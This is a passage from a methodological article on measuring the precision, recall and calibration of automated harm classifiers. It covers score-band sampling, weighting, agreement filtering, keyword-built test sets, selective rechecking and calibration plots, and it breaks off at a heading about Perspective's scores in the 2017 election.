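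With these labels alone, recall at a threshold of 0.8 could be anywhere from 8% to 80%. If none of the 18,000 middle comments are harmful, the stream has 2,000 harmful comments, the platform flags 1,600 of them, and recall is 80%. If all 18,000 are harmful, the total is 20,000 and recall is 8%. The true value is 41%. Precision at a threshold of 0.6 is almost as uncertain. It could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, depending on how many of the 3,000 comments scored from 0.6 to 0.8 are harmful.

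An analyst could narrow these ranges by assuming that the harmful share in the middle bands lies between the shares at the two ends, 0.5% and 80%. That seems safe, but recall at 0.8 could still be anything from 10% to 77%. Assuming that the middle scores are calibrated would give a single answer, but their calibration is what needed testing. Under that assumption, 30%, 50% and 70% of the comments in the three middle bands would be harmful, which makes 7,600 harmful comments and a recall of 17%, less than half the true value.

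Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, develop bounds of this kind for the share of toxic texts when the only evidence is language models' verdicts. Their starting point is that, without an outside check on the models' error rates, the verdicts are consistent with any share from 0% to 100%. Agreement among several models does not narrow this range, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

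The bounds become useful once a labelled sample sets minimum standards for a model. Let m be the share of texts that the model flags, a the least its recall could be, and b the least share of harmless texts that it leaves unflagged. Then the toxic share lies between

(m + b − 1) / b and m / a

The upper bound holds because the model flags at least a fraction a of the toxic texts, so the toxic share times a cannot exceed m. The lower bound holds because the model flags at most a fraction 1 − b of the harmless texts, so any other flagged texts must be toxic.

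Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 texts with expert labels, of which 65% were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them, with a recall of 79.5%, and left 87.1% of the harmless texts unflagged. The bounds are therefore 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the two rates widens them to 46.8% and 74.4%. These are wide ranges for a model that was right 82% of the time, mainly because the method assumes only that the error rates are no worse than the stated ones. If they were exactly right, simple algebra would give the toxic share:

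toxic share = (m − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For GPT-4 this is (0.562 − 0.129) / (0.795 − 0.129), which is 65%. The agreement is expected because all the figures come from the same 1,000 texts. A set in which most texts are toxic is also weak evidence of how tight the bounds would be for a stream with 4% harm.

Error rates from a two-band sample also make the formula return the wrong base rate. The invented platform flags 5% of its comments at a threshold of 0.6. With the true recall and false-alarm rate, the formula returns the correct base rate, 3.9%. With the two-band sample's recall of 99% and false-alarm rate of 17%, it returns −14%. A base rate can't be negative, so somebody would notice this error, but in a stream with a larger share of flagged comments the same mistake could produce a believable number.

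### Weighting each band back to its real size

The remedy is to label some comments from every band and then to count each one as many times as the band requires. The sampling weight of a labelled comment is the number of comments in its band divided by the number of labels from that band. With 100 labels per band, the example looks like this:

| Score | Comments | Weight of each label | Harmful among 100 labels | Estimated harmful in the band |
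|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 80,000 | 800 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 5,000 | 50 | 12 | 600 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| 0.8–1 | 2,000 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| All | 100,000 | | | 3,900 |

The weighted total is 3,900 harmful comments, which gives the true base rate of 3.9%. Without weights, the estimate would be 25%, because 126.5 of the 500 labelled comments are harmful. Weighting also corrects the other measures. At a threshold of 0.6, the weighted number of harmful comments flagged is 900 + 1,600 = 2,500, so precision is 2,500 / 5,000 and recall is 2,500 / 3,900, the same as in the full stream. The same 500 labels can also be used to estimate precision and recall at a threshold of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8.

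The counts from each band should be weighted and added together before a measure such as recall is calculated from them. Averaging measures calculated separately in each band can give a badly wrong result. At a threshold of 0.6, recall is 0% within each of the three lower bands and 100% within each of the two upper ones, so an average weighted by band size would be 5%, not 64%. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes its weighted F1 as a sum of the F1 scores for each tenth of the score range, which generally differs from the F1 of the whole collection.

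A smooth curve can serve the same purpose as bands. Wu and Resnick fit a curve that gives the probability of a positive label at each score, apply it to every item in the collection, and add up the probabilities. On four simulated collections of 20,000 items, with up to 200 labels from each of ten bands, their estimates of the share of positives were within about one percentage point of the true shares, which ranged from 20% to 31%. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave between 35% and 40% for all four collections. In real news comments from August 2021, they found that Perspective's scores were higher than the share of comments that a majority of five raters called toxic, as Vidgen and colleagues had found for election tweets.

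*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026), a study outside content moderation, shows how much difference the weights can make. It tested whether image generators draw better when they first write a plan. An AI judge rated each image 0, 1 or 2. To check the judge, four people rated 168 images, seven for each combination of experimental condition and judge's score. Some conditions had many more high scores than others, so sampling each score equally misrepresented each condition differently. Without weights, the estimate of the judge's bias was off by more than 0.38 in one condition, about as large as one of the study's main effects, a gain of 0.40 when the generator wrote its own plan. The weighted estimate was that the judge rated images only 0.07 lower than the people did on average, and its bias did not differ significantly between conditions.

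But weighting does not add information, and Xu and colleagues had only 21 images per condition, too few to detect a bias below about 0.45 in any one condition. Two people later rated images for 40 new prompts under four of the conditions, and their ratings showed that the judge's scores had overstated one difference between conditions by about 0.35.

### Why the bottom band needs the most labels

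The table above uses the average result for the bottom band, half a harmful comment among 100 labels, but a real sample contains a whole number. With a true share of 0.5%, the sample has a 61% chance of containing no harmful comments, a 30% chance of containing one and a 9% chance of containing more. Each one found counts as 800 harmful comments in the recall estimate. At a threshold of 0.6, the estimated recall is 71% if the annotators find none, 58% if they find one and 49% if they find two.

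Finding no harmful comments in a sample of 100 therefore doesn't prove that the low-scoring comments are all harmless. If 3% of them were harmful, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of containing none. The usual 95% upper limit is therefore about 3%, or 2,400 missed comments out of 80,000. Recall would fall to 42% if that many were missed, since the platform flags 2,500 harmful comments and another 1,000 are in the two bands just below the threshold. When a sample contains no harmful comments, dividing 3 by the number of labels gives the approximate limit. With 300 labels the limit is 1%, or 800 comments, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%, or 80.

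Cronin and Vickers show that when only a few patients with negative results are checked, one or two missed cases can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. In their example, 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which gave a corrected sensitivity of 57%. It would have been 77% with 2 such patients, 87% with 1 and 100% with none. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% and had no missed cases among the patients it checked. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

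They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had their diagnosis confirmed, mostly those with high test results. The test's true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in 95% of the runs. A study of 100 people with complete information would be about as precise. The correction was right on average, but the estimates varied widely because too few people with low results had a confirmed diagnosis.

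The precision of the invented platform's recall estimate depends mostly on how many labels it has in the bottom band. With 100 labels per band, the standard error of estimated recall at 0.6 is about 10 percentage points. Adding 300 labels to the bottom band lowers it to about 6.4 points, while spreading them evenly over the other four bands leaves it at 9.9. The bottom band holds only a tenth of the harmful comments, but it contains so many comments overall that a small error in its estimated harmful share affects the recall estimate more than the errors in the other four bands combined.

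Statisticians have a rule for dividing labels between bands, the Neyman allocation, which gives each band labels in proportion to

n × √(h × (1 − h))

To estimate the base rate in the example, the rule puts half the labels in the bottom band and 17%, 14%, 12% and 7% in the others, from low scores to high. The top band, where annotators would find most of the harm, gets the fewest labels. With 500 labels allocated this way, the estimate of 3,900 harmful comments has a standard error of about 510. The standard error is about 640 with 100 labels per band and about 870 with 500 comments drawn at random from the whole stream. All three methods are correct on average, so the rule's only advantage is a smaller standard error.

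The rule requires each band's harmful share, which is what the platform is trying to find out. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend a pilot in which the platform labels a few comments in every band, estimates the harmful shares from them, and uses those estimates in the rule to allocate its remaining labels. Before applying the rule, they add one imaginary harmful comment and one imaginary harmless one to each band's pilot results. Otherwise a band with no harmful comments in the pilot would seem to have no uncertainty and would get no more labels, even if it were the bottom band.

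Wei and colleagues were interested in recall because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the term. They argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall. To show why, they built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords, and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it found only a third of the toxic comments.

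Precision is cheap to estimate, since the platform only has to label a random sample of what it removed. Recall requires a search for harm among everything that it left up. To estimate a harmful share p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

96 × (1 − p) / p

labels. After the keyword filter had done its work, 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic, which by this formula calls for about 2,250 labels. For a share of 0.5%, as in the bottom band of the example, the number is 19,000, and for one in 1,000 it is 96,000.

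Wei and colleagues found that using a second, better classifier to divide the remaining comments into bands could save up to half of the labels. A poor second classifier would save fewer labels, but it can't bias the result, because people still decide which comments are harmful. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands of equal width. In the invented stream, equal numbers would mean splitting the huge bottom band. Suppose 60,000 of its comments score below 0.05 and include only 60 of the 400 harmful ones. By treating them as a separate band, the platform could estimate the total of 400 equally well with 37% fewer labels.

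The benefit of sampling by score band varies with the data. In simulations for the central bank tool, which finds the topics that firms discuss in interviews, the recall estimate had a standard deviation of 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with 60 texts taken from each of ten score bands. The standard deviation of the precision estimate fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

### Balanced samples in current research

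Few researchers would deliberately label only the extremes, but many label equal numbers of items from each predicted class. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* to check a classifier that sorted people's messages to a chatbot into collaborative and directive ones. They took 100 of 3,171 messages, balanced between the two labels, and explained that balancing keeps easy agreement on one dominant label from inflating the result.

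A balanced sample is useful because it would expose a classifier that flags nothing, which agrees with the labels 96% of the time on a random sample of the invented stream. But a balanced sample can also overstate recall. If the platform labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged comments at a threshold of 0.6, it measures precision correctly at 50% but gets an apparent recall of 97% instead of 64%. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* warns of the same error in classifiers that search health records, where researchers often add extra positive cases to the validation sample and then forget to adjust for them.

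Weighting can fully correct a balanced sample of this kind, at least for the threshold in use. Every comment in the stream had some chance of selection, so weights of 50 for the flagged comments and 950 for the unflagged ones restore the correct recall. Weighting cannot correct the two-band sample, because no comments with middle scores were labelled.

Reweighting the labelled sample to match the full set sometimes makes little difference. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether chatbots' claims about their users had any support in what the users had said. To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the 143,616 claims, 100 from each of the judge's four categories. On the simpler question of whether a claim went too far, the person and the judge agreed 95.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. Weighting the four categories by their average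 shares in the full set gives an agreement of 94.8% and a kappa of 0.89. The figures change little because the full set was fairly balanced, with 42% of claims in the two categories that counted as going too far, compared with 50% in the labelled sample.

Even here, the weights help estimate how many claims went too far. The judge marked 41.6% of claims as going too far, but the person's labels, once weighted, imply a rate of about 45.5%, because the person disagreed mostly about claims the judge had accepted as reasonable. Harm classifiers usually work on streams that are much less balanced than this, so weighted and unweighted figures will tend to differ more.

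### When labelling the extremes is enough

Labelling a few of the items with the highest and lowest scores is a reasonable way to check whether a classifier is badly broken. Somebody may have read the score for "safe" as the score for "unsafe", matched the scores to the wrong comments, or run an English model on Bangla text. Such faults tend to show at the extremes, and checking takes only a few minutes.

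Labelling twenty random comments from the top band is enough to check whether the scores are related to harm. In the example, about 16 of them should be harmful. If the scores were unrelated to harm, each comment would have only the base-rate chance of 3.9% of being harmful, and the probability of finding five or more harmful ones would be below one in 1,000. Labelling twenty from the bottom band would reveal a reversed scale, since many of them would then be harmful, but not a moderate rate of missed harm. Even if none of the twenty is harmful, that result is compatible with a harmful share of 14% in the band.

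If the platform acts only on comments scored 0.8 or higher, it can estimate the precision of those actions without weights by labelling a random sample of those comments. That sample isn't enough to estimate recall, or to predict what would happen if the platform lowered its threshold.

A platform that labels only its highest- and lowest-scoring comments should report the harmful share in each band, for example "16 of 20 top-scoring comments and 0 of 20 low-scoring ones were harmful". Readers can then see that it labelled no comments from the middle of the scale, which they couldn't tell if it pooled the forty labels into an accuracy of 90%.

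## Other ways hard cases drop out of a test set

Researchers can also lose hard cases when they select test items by label or source, and weighting the remaining items can seldom correct for this.

### Keeping only the items that raters agree on

Many researchers test a classifier only on items that most or all of their annotators labelled the same way. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023), in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, had four people label 1,000 German tweets and tested their hate classifier on the 900 where at least three agreed. For a harder question, which argumentative strategy a tweet used, only 677 tweets met the same standard. They then ran the classifiers on more than a million tweets, which must have included many like those they had left out of the test.

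In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025) built a test set of sentences from reviews of scientific papers. Two annotators rated 300 sentences, discussed their disagreements, and raised their kappa from 0.60 to 0.92. The test set contained the 277 sentences they agreed on, plus 36 from a pilot. One excluded sentence was "While the selected baseline is important, it is not sufficient", which one annotator found unconstructive and the other harmless. Dropping items rated in the middle of a scale has much the same effect. Hu, for example, excluded the ToxiGen statements that people had scored 3 out of 5 for toxicity.

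To see what such a filter does, suppose that a share q of readers would call a comment toxic and that five random readers label it. The probability that all five agree is

q^5 + (1 − q)^5

and among the comments that pass, the share labelled toxic is

q^5 / (q^5 + (1 − q)^5)

| Readers who find the comment toxic | Chance that all five agree | Labelled toxic, among comments that pass |
|---|---|---|
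| 10% | 59% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 17% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 9% | 12% |
| 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 70% | 17% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.998% |

The filter removes most of the divisive comments and also distorts the labels of those that remain. If a classifier correctly gives a score of 0.3 to comments that 30% of readers find toxic, the score would seem far too high, because only 1.4% of those that pass the filter are labelled toxic. A correct score of 0.7 would seem too low. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated for a random reader therefore fails this test, while one that pushes every score towards 0 or 1 does well.

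The filter also raises accuracy. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter, and measured how well a classifier detected offensive tweets at each level of agreement. They also relabelled 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language, and repeated the analysis on 81 sets of results submitted to the competition. In *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Allen, Polat and Groth (2024) report a similar breakdown for a GPT-4 system that detects hallucinations, meaning generated text that its source does not support. That task does not involve harm, but it also depends on human judgement.

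| Agreement among five raters | Offensive tweets, F1 | OffensEval 2020, average F1 | Hallucinations (not harm), accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.860 | 0.915 | 92.9% |
| Four of five | 0.768 | 0.817 | 85.4% |
| Three of five | 0.574 | 0.656 | 62.1% |

The hallucination system was right on 81% of all 499 items. Its accuracy would have been 89% without the 145 items that split the raters three to two, and 93% on the unanimous items alone.

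Some of this fall comes from the labels. When readers are divided, the majority verdict of a five-member panel depends partly on who sits on it, which no classifier can predict. But the labels of split items still carry some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on split tweets alone, it reached an F1 of 0.639, which fell to 0.505 after they replaced the labels with random ones.

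Easy items can also dominate an unfiltered test set. In the relabelled OffensEval sample, annotators agreed unanimously on 76% of the tweets and split three to two on 10%. Leonardelli and colleagues estimate that the proportions were 69% and 12% in the 400,000 tweets from which they drew their own sample, so the OffensEval test set was not much easier than ordinary Twitter. The competition's high scores are probably a fair summary of average performance, but they give little information about performance on the tweets that moderators find difficult.

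Filtering does more damage when the harmful class is rare. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon and had at least three people label each one. 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech by a majority of their raters, but only 1.3% by all of them. Requiring unanimity would have removed about three-quarters of the hateful tweets.

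Agreement filtering gives clean labels, which is a good argument for using it on training data. Leonardelli and colleagues got an F1 of 0.746 by training on 900 unanimous tweets and 0.745 by training on 2,700 tweets at all three levels of agreement. Training on only the unanimous and four-to-one tweets did slightly better, at 0.755. Researchers can use a filtered test set to support the claim that a classifier recognises clear cases, or does so better than a competitor, but not to estimate accuracy on the whole stream or to choose a threshold, since the comments near a threshold are often the ones that divide people. Those who have already paid for several labels per item can keep every item and report results by level of agreement at no extra cost.

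### Testing blatant harm against harmless text

A developer may also build a test set from two separate sources, such as known abuse and encyclopedia articles. Medical researchers call this a case-control design when they use it to evaluate a diagnostic test. They test healthy volunteers and people known to be ill, and leave out the patients with mild or confusing symptoms whom doctors most need help with. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, and the resulting error is now called spectrum bias.

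Suppose that in the invented stream the blatantly harmful comments all score above 0.8 and the plainly harmless ones all score below 0.2. A test on 100 of each would give an AUC of 1 and, at any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, an accuracy of 100% and a kappa of 1. The two-band sample, which included some harmless comments with high scores, gave only 90% accuracy.

Medical researchers have measured the size of the bias with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines recall and the false-alarm rate:

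odds ratio = [recall / (1 − recall)] / [false-alarm rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)]

In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) compared results for 218 tests. Studies that recruited the ill and the healthy separately reported odds ratios three times as high as those from studies of ordinary patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) found odds ratios 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, which is compatible with no bias.

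At a threshold of 0.6, the invented classifier has an odds ratio of 67. If a case-control test tripled that ratio and left the false-alarm rate at 2.6%, the apparent recall would rise from 64% to 84%. The factor of three is an average over medical tests, and the bias for a harm classifier could be smaller or much larger, depending on how extreme its test items are.

Perspective's results on the peer-review sentences show how much a test on blatant abuse could miss. Luo and colleagues labelled 131 of their 313 sentences toxic, but Perspective gave the whole set an average score of 0.03 and no sentence more than 0.32, so it would have flagged nothing at the usual thresholds. This is partly because Luo and colleagues defined toxicity differently, counting vague or unhelpful criticism as toxic. Still, a journal editor who had seen Perspective separate insults from ordinary prose might have expected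 it to catch at least the sarcasm and personal attacks.

Matched pairs are a more careful version of this design. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used them to train and test probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, for concepts such as ambition and envy. A language model wrote two texts from the same sentence template, one with the concept and one without it. An AI classifier then labelled both texts, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the sentence structure.

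Someone testing a harm classifier could use matched pairs of texts to check whether it reacts to hostility or only to the name of a group. If it cannot tell a threat against a group from a friendly remark about the same group, it needs no further testing. Passing is less informative, because discarding pairs without opposite labels also discards borderline texts. Matched pairs support claims about which features a classifier responds to, and a cheap case-control test can show that a classifier is useless, but neither gives the precision or recall that a moderator should expect.

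### Collecting candidates by keyword

A random sample from a large platform contains very little hate speech, so researchers have often searched for slurs and other hateful terms and labelled what they found. *Hate Lingo* (2018) describes an especially strict version of this method, which kept 28,318 tweets that contained an explicit hate expression, mentioned another account and used a word such as "you". Annotators judged 97.8% of a sample of them to be hate speech. The set is a good source of directed, explicit hate, but a classifier's recall on it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects hate expressed in other words.

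Two studies led by the same researcher measured the consequences by comparing such test sets with random samples. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) began with a list of 89 hateful terms and 45 names of communities often targeted by hate in Nigeria. They used the list to find 1,607 tweets for training, and found another 2,405 by repeatedly labelling tweets that a classifier rated as likely to be hateful. For evaluation, they labelled 30,000 random Nigerian tweets, of which only 49 were hateful. Of these 49, 93.8% contained none of the listed terms, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample.

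A keyword test set would therefore represent about 3 of the 49 hateful tweets. If a classifier catches 90% of hateful tweets that contain a listed term and 30% of the others, its recall would be 90% on the keyword set and about 34% on the platform. If every tweet in the test set contains a listed term, no weighting can reveal the difference.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to eight languages and four English-speaking countries. It used 20,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022 for each language and country, and three trained annotators labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The comparison sets were existing academic datasets and HateCheck, which consists of short texts that test known weaknesses of hate classifiers. Both studies report average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged here over many classifiers.

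| Study | Test set | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HateDay | HateCheck | 87.2% |
| HateDay | Academic datasets | 40% |
| HateDay | Random tweets | 9.4% |
| NaijaHate | Tweets that the classifiers scored highest | 81.9% |
| NaijaHate | Held-out part of the training data | 73.8% |
| NaijaHate | Random tweets | 20.9% |

These large gaps don't come only from missing hard cases. Like precision at a single threshold, average precision depends on the base rate, which is about 31% in English hate speech datasets, according to the Nigerian study. The invented classifier has an average precision of 51% on its own stream, where 3.9% of comments are harmful. If its recall and false-alarm rate at each threshold stayed the same, its average precision would be 84% with 31% of comments harmful and 22% with 0.7% harmful. A change in the base rate alone could therefore explain much of the fall.

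The fall affects moderators whatever its cause, but a researcher who wants to know whether the old test items were too easy has to compare recall and false-alarm rates, or look at the content. Political hate was much more common in the random tweets than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries in HateDay, and classifiers did better where the tweets and the datasets had more similar content (correlation 0.76). Hateful tweets that the best classifier left out of its top 1% of scores were also more likely to have divided the annotators, so an agreement filter would have removed some of these misses from the test set.

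The random samples included wrongly flagged texts of kinds that a narrower collection might not contain. In HateDay, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets per set were offensive but not hateful. In the Nigerian study, a classifier trained on American data gave very high scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur. That classifier had an average precision of 84% on held-out American data and 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets.

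Keyword collection is cheap, and a shared test set can let researchers compare classifiers even if every figure is too high. In the Nigerian study, the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly the same across its three test sets. In HateDay, however, the order reversed in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. On academic data in Spanish, the best open-source classifier beat Perspective by 54.9% to 50.9%, but on random Spanish tweets Perspective led by 34.1% to 11.6%. Some of the open-source classifiers may have learned from the same academic datasets, which would give them an advantage there. A keyword test set can still support the claim that a classifier catches hate containing the listed terms, and it can suggest which classifiers deserve a more expensive test.

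Only a test that covers the whole stream can show how much work a threshold would create. With the best classifier in the Nigerian study, moderators would find 60% of hateful tweets by reviewing the top-scoring 1% of all tweets, and 76% by reviewing the top 10%. To find more than 80% of the hateful tweets in HateDay, they would generally have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English means 5.1 million a day.

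Getting these figures by random sampling takes a lot of labelling. The Nigerian team labelled about 600 tweets for every hateful one they found, and a recall of 60% based on 49 tweets has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The 12 HateDay sets contain between 31 and 430 hateful tweets each. Weighted sampling by score band would require less labelling. Researchers can also safely add items from a keyword search if they sample the tweets without keywords too and weight both groups.

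### Rechecking only the disagreements

A researcher can also make a test easier after the labelling is finished, by rechecking only the items on which the classifier and the annotator disagree. Rechecking them seems sensible, since the annotator may be the one who is wrong, but every label changed this way brings the annotator closer to the classifier.

In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026), an annotator labelled 98 language model outputs for attempts to use a software tool, a task unrelated to harm, and disagreed with the paper's classifier on 13. The annotator then rechecked only those 13 and changed 10 labels to match the classifier, which raised kappa from 0.713 to 0.936. Wang and Sang attribute the rise to rechecking only the disagreements, which meant that agreement could only go up, and they do not treat the higher figure as a measure of reliability.

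Their follow-up suggests much of the correction was nevertheless justified. The annotator had often stopped reading before reaching the tool call, and in one case the call was missing from the shortened text the annotator saw. A second annotator, who read the full outputs without seeing any earlier labels, also reached a kappa of 0.936 with the classifier. A third person then settled all 15 items on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree, and decided against the classifier on 6. The final kappa was 0.871, lower than after the one-sided recheck but well above the original figure.

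An example shows which part of a recheck is useful and which part is bias. Suppose a classifier classifies 850 of 1,000 comments correctly, and an annotator mislabels 10% of the 1,000 at random.

| | Annotator right | Annotator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 765 | 85 |
| Classifier wrong | 135 | 15 |

The classifier and the annotator agree on 780 comments, 765 that both got right and 15 that both got wrong, so the classifier's apparent accuracy is 78%, below its true accuracy of 85%. A perfect recheck of the 220 disagreements corrects the annotator's 85 mistakes and raises the figure to 86.5%, which is slightly too high because the 15 shared mistakes still count as correct. The larger danger is that the annotator, knowing these labels are in dispute, accepts the classifier's answers too readily. If the annotator wrongly accepts them on a third of the 135 comments that only the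 classifier got wrong, its apparent accuracy rises to 91%.

Selective rechecking is an efficient way to clean up labels, since in this example 85 of the annotator's 100 mistakes are among the 22% of comments that are rechecked. It can also expose a fault in the instructions or the display, as it did for Wang and Sang. The corrected labels are suitable for training, but the rise in agreement is not evidence that the classifier is good. To estimate accuracy, the researchers should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements, and hide both earlier answers from the checker. In the example, about 2% of the agreements would be shared mistakes, and subtracting them would bring the estimate back to 85%.

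## Drawing and reading a calibration plot when people disagree about harm

A platform that has chosen an event and labelled comments from the whole range of scores can check whether 70% of the comments scored 0.7 are harmful. The usual tool is a calibration plot, which graphs the observed share of harmful comments against the score. If the scores are calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, where the share equals the score. Scores are too high where points fall below the diagonal and too low where they fall above it.

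### Drawing the plot

1. Score the whole stream, or a large random sample of it, and divide the scale into bins.
2. Count the items in each bin.
3. Choose items at random within each bin, and have people label them without seeing the scores.
4. For each bin, plot the harmful share against the average score, with a 95% interval.
5. Under the plot, draw a bar for the share of the stream that each bin holds.

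For the invented stream, suppose the platform labels 200 comments from the large bottom band and 100 from each of the others, and the results happen to match the true shares. The intervals use the Wilson method, which still works when a share is close to zero.

| Average score | Share of stream | Harmful labels | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.1–2.8% |
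| 0.3 | 10% | 4 of 100 | 4% | 1.6–9.8% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 12 of 100 | 12% | 7–20% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |

The points stay near the bottom of the graph at low scores and then rise steeply between 0.7 and 0.9. All five lie below the diagonal and none of the intervals reaches it, so the scores are too high throughout. The interval at 0.7 is still wide, and narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 320 labels from that bin.

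Each point's position depends on the average score in its bin, which may be far from the middle of the bin. If most comments in the bottom bin scored close to 0 and the bin's average was 0.03, the gap there would be 2.5 percentage points instead of 9.5. The calculations below assume that every comment has the score the table gives for its bin.

Some analysts prefer bins with equal numbers of items. In this stream, five such bins would put four points below 0.2 and combine all items scoring from 0.2 to 1 into the fifth, which would have an average score of 0.47 and a harmful share of 17.5%. That plot would not help anyone choose between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8.

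### Two summary numbers

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between score and observed frequency, weighted by the items in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin × |observed harmful share − average score|)

The gaps in the example are 0.095, 0.26, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.10. The ECE depends heavily on the weights.

| Weights | Calculation | ECE |
|---|---|---|
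| Share of the stream | 0.8 × 0.095 + 0.1 × 0.26 + 0.05 × 0.38 + 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.10 | 0.135 |
| Equal for all five bins | (0.095 + 0.26 + 0.38 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 5 | 0.247 |
| Equal for the top and bottom bins only | (0.095 + 0.10) / 2 | 0.098 |

An analyst who labels 100 comments from each band and forgets the sampling weights will report 0.247. An analyst who labels only the extreme bands will report 0.098, the lowest of the three, because that sample leaves out the bands where the scores are furthest from the truth.

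Even the correctly weighted figure is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. More than half of the 0.135 comes from the bottom band, where few platforms would set one. The largest gap, at a score of 0.7, contributes only 0.012. ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, or measure how well a classifier separates harmful comments from harmless ones. A classifier that gave every comment a score of 0.039, the base rate, would have an ECE of 0 but would be useless for deciding which comments are harmful.

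The number of bins and labels also affects ECE. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so wide bins can make ECE too low. This is one reason *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reports a second measure alongside it. Small samples raise ECE. With 20 labels in a bin, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5 would show an average gap of about 0.09 by chance alone.

The second measure is the Brier score:

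Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. Lower scores are better. A comment scored 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 if it is harmful and 0.49 if it is harmless. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest Brier score by stating the true probability.

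| Prediction for each comment | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's score | 0.135 | 0.049 |
| 0.039 for every comment | 0 | 0.037 |
| The true harmful share in its band | 0 | 0.023 |

The invented classifier ranks comments well, with an AUC of about 0.92, but its scores are worse as probabilities than the base rate applied to every comment. The Brier score also separates the last two rows, which ECE cannot. Both measures depend on the mix of items. With equal numbers of comments from the five bands, the classifier's Brier score would be 0.182, almost four times its value on the stream.

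### Harm frequency and correctness

Many papers draw a different graph under the same name. It plots how often the classifier is correct against its confidence, which is the higher of the probabilities it gives to "harmful" and "not harmful". For a harm score s, the confidence is the larger of s and 1 − s, so scores of 0.3 and 0.7 both have a confidence of 0.7.

| Confidence | Comments | Correct |
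|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82,000 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 13,000 | 81% |

(For the 5,000 comments scored 0.5, the classifier favours neither answer.) On this graph the invented classifier looks too cautious, since it is right on 81% of the 13,000 comments where its confidence is 0.7. But 10,000 of those comments have a score of 0.3, and the classifier is right on 96% of them. The other 3,000 have a score of 0.7, and it is right on only 30% of them. If a platform lowered its threshold to 0.6 because of this graph, half of its flags would be wrong.

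To choose a threshold, a platform therefore needs the plot of harm frequency against harm score. The older form of ECE also compares one class's frequency with its score. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, trace ECE to a 2015 method for two-class problems, which other researchers adapted to many classes in 2017 by using only the model's top answer.

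The correctness version suits a developer who wants to know how often a model is confidently wrong. Lek and colleagues, for example, report the share of test items that each guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This share is a useful warning, but it counts a threat scored 0.05 and a harmless joke scored 0.95 as the same kind of mistake.

### Perspective's scores in the 2017 election

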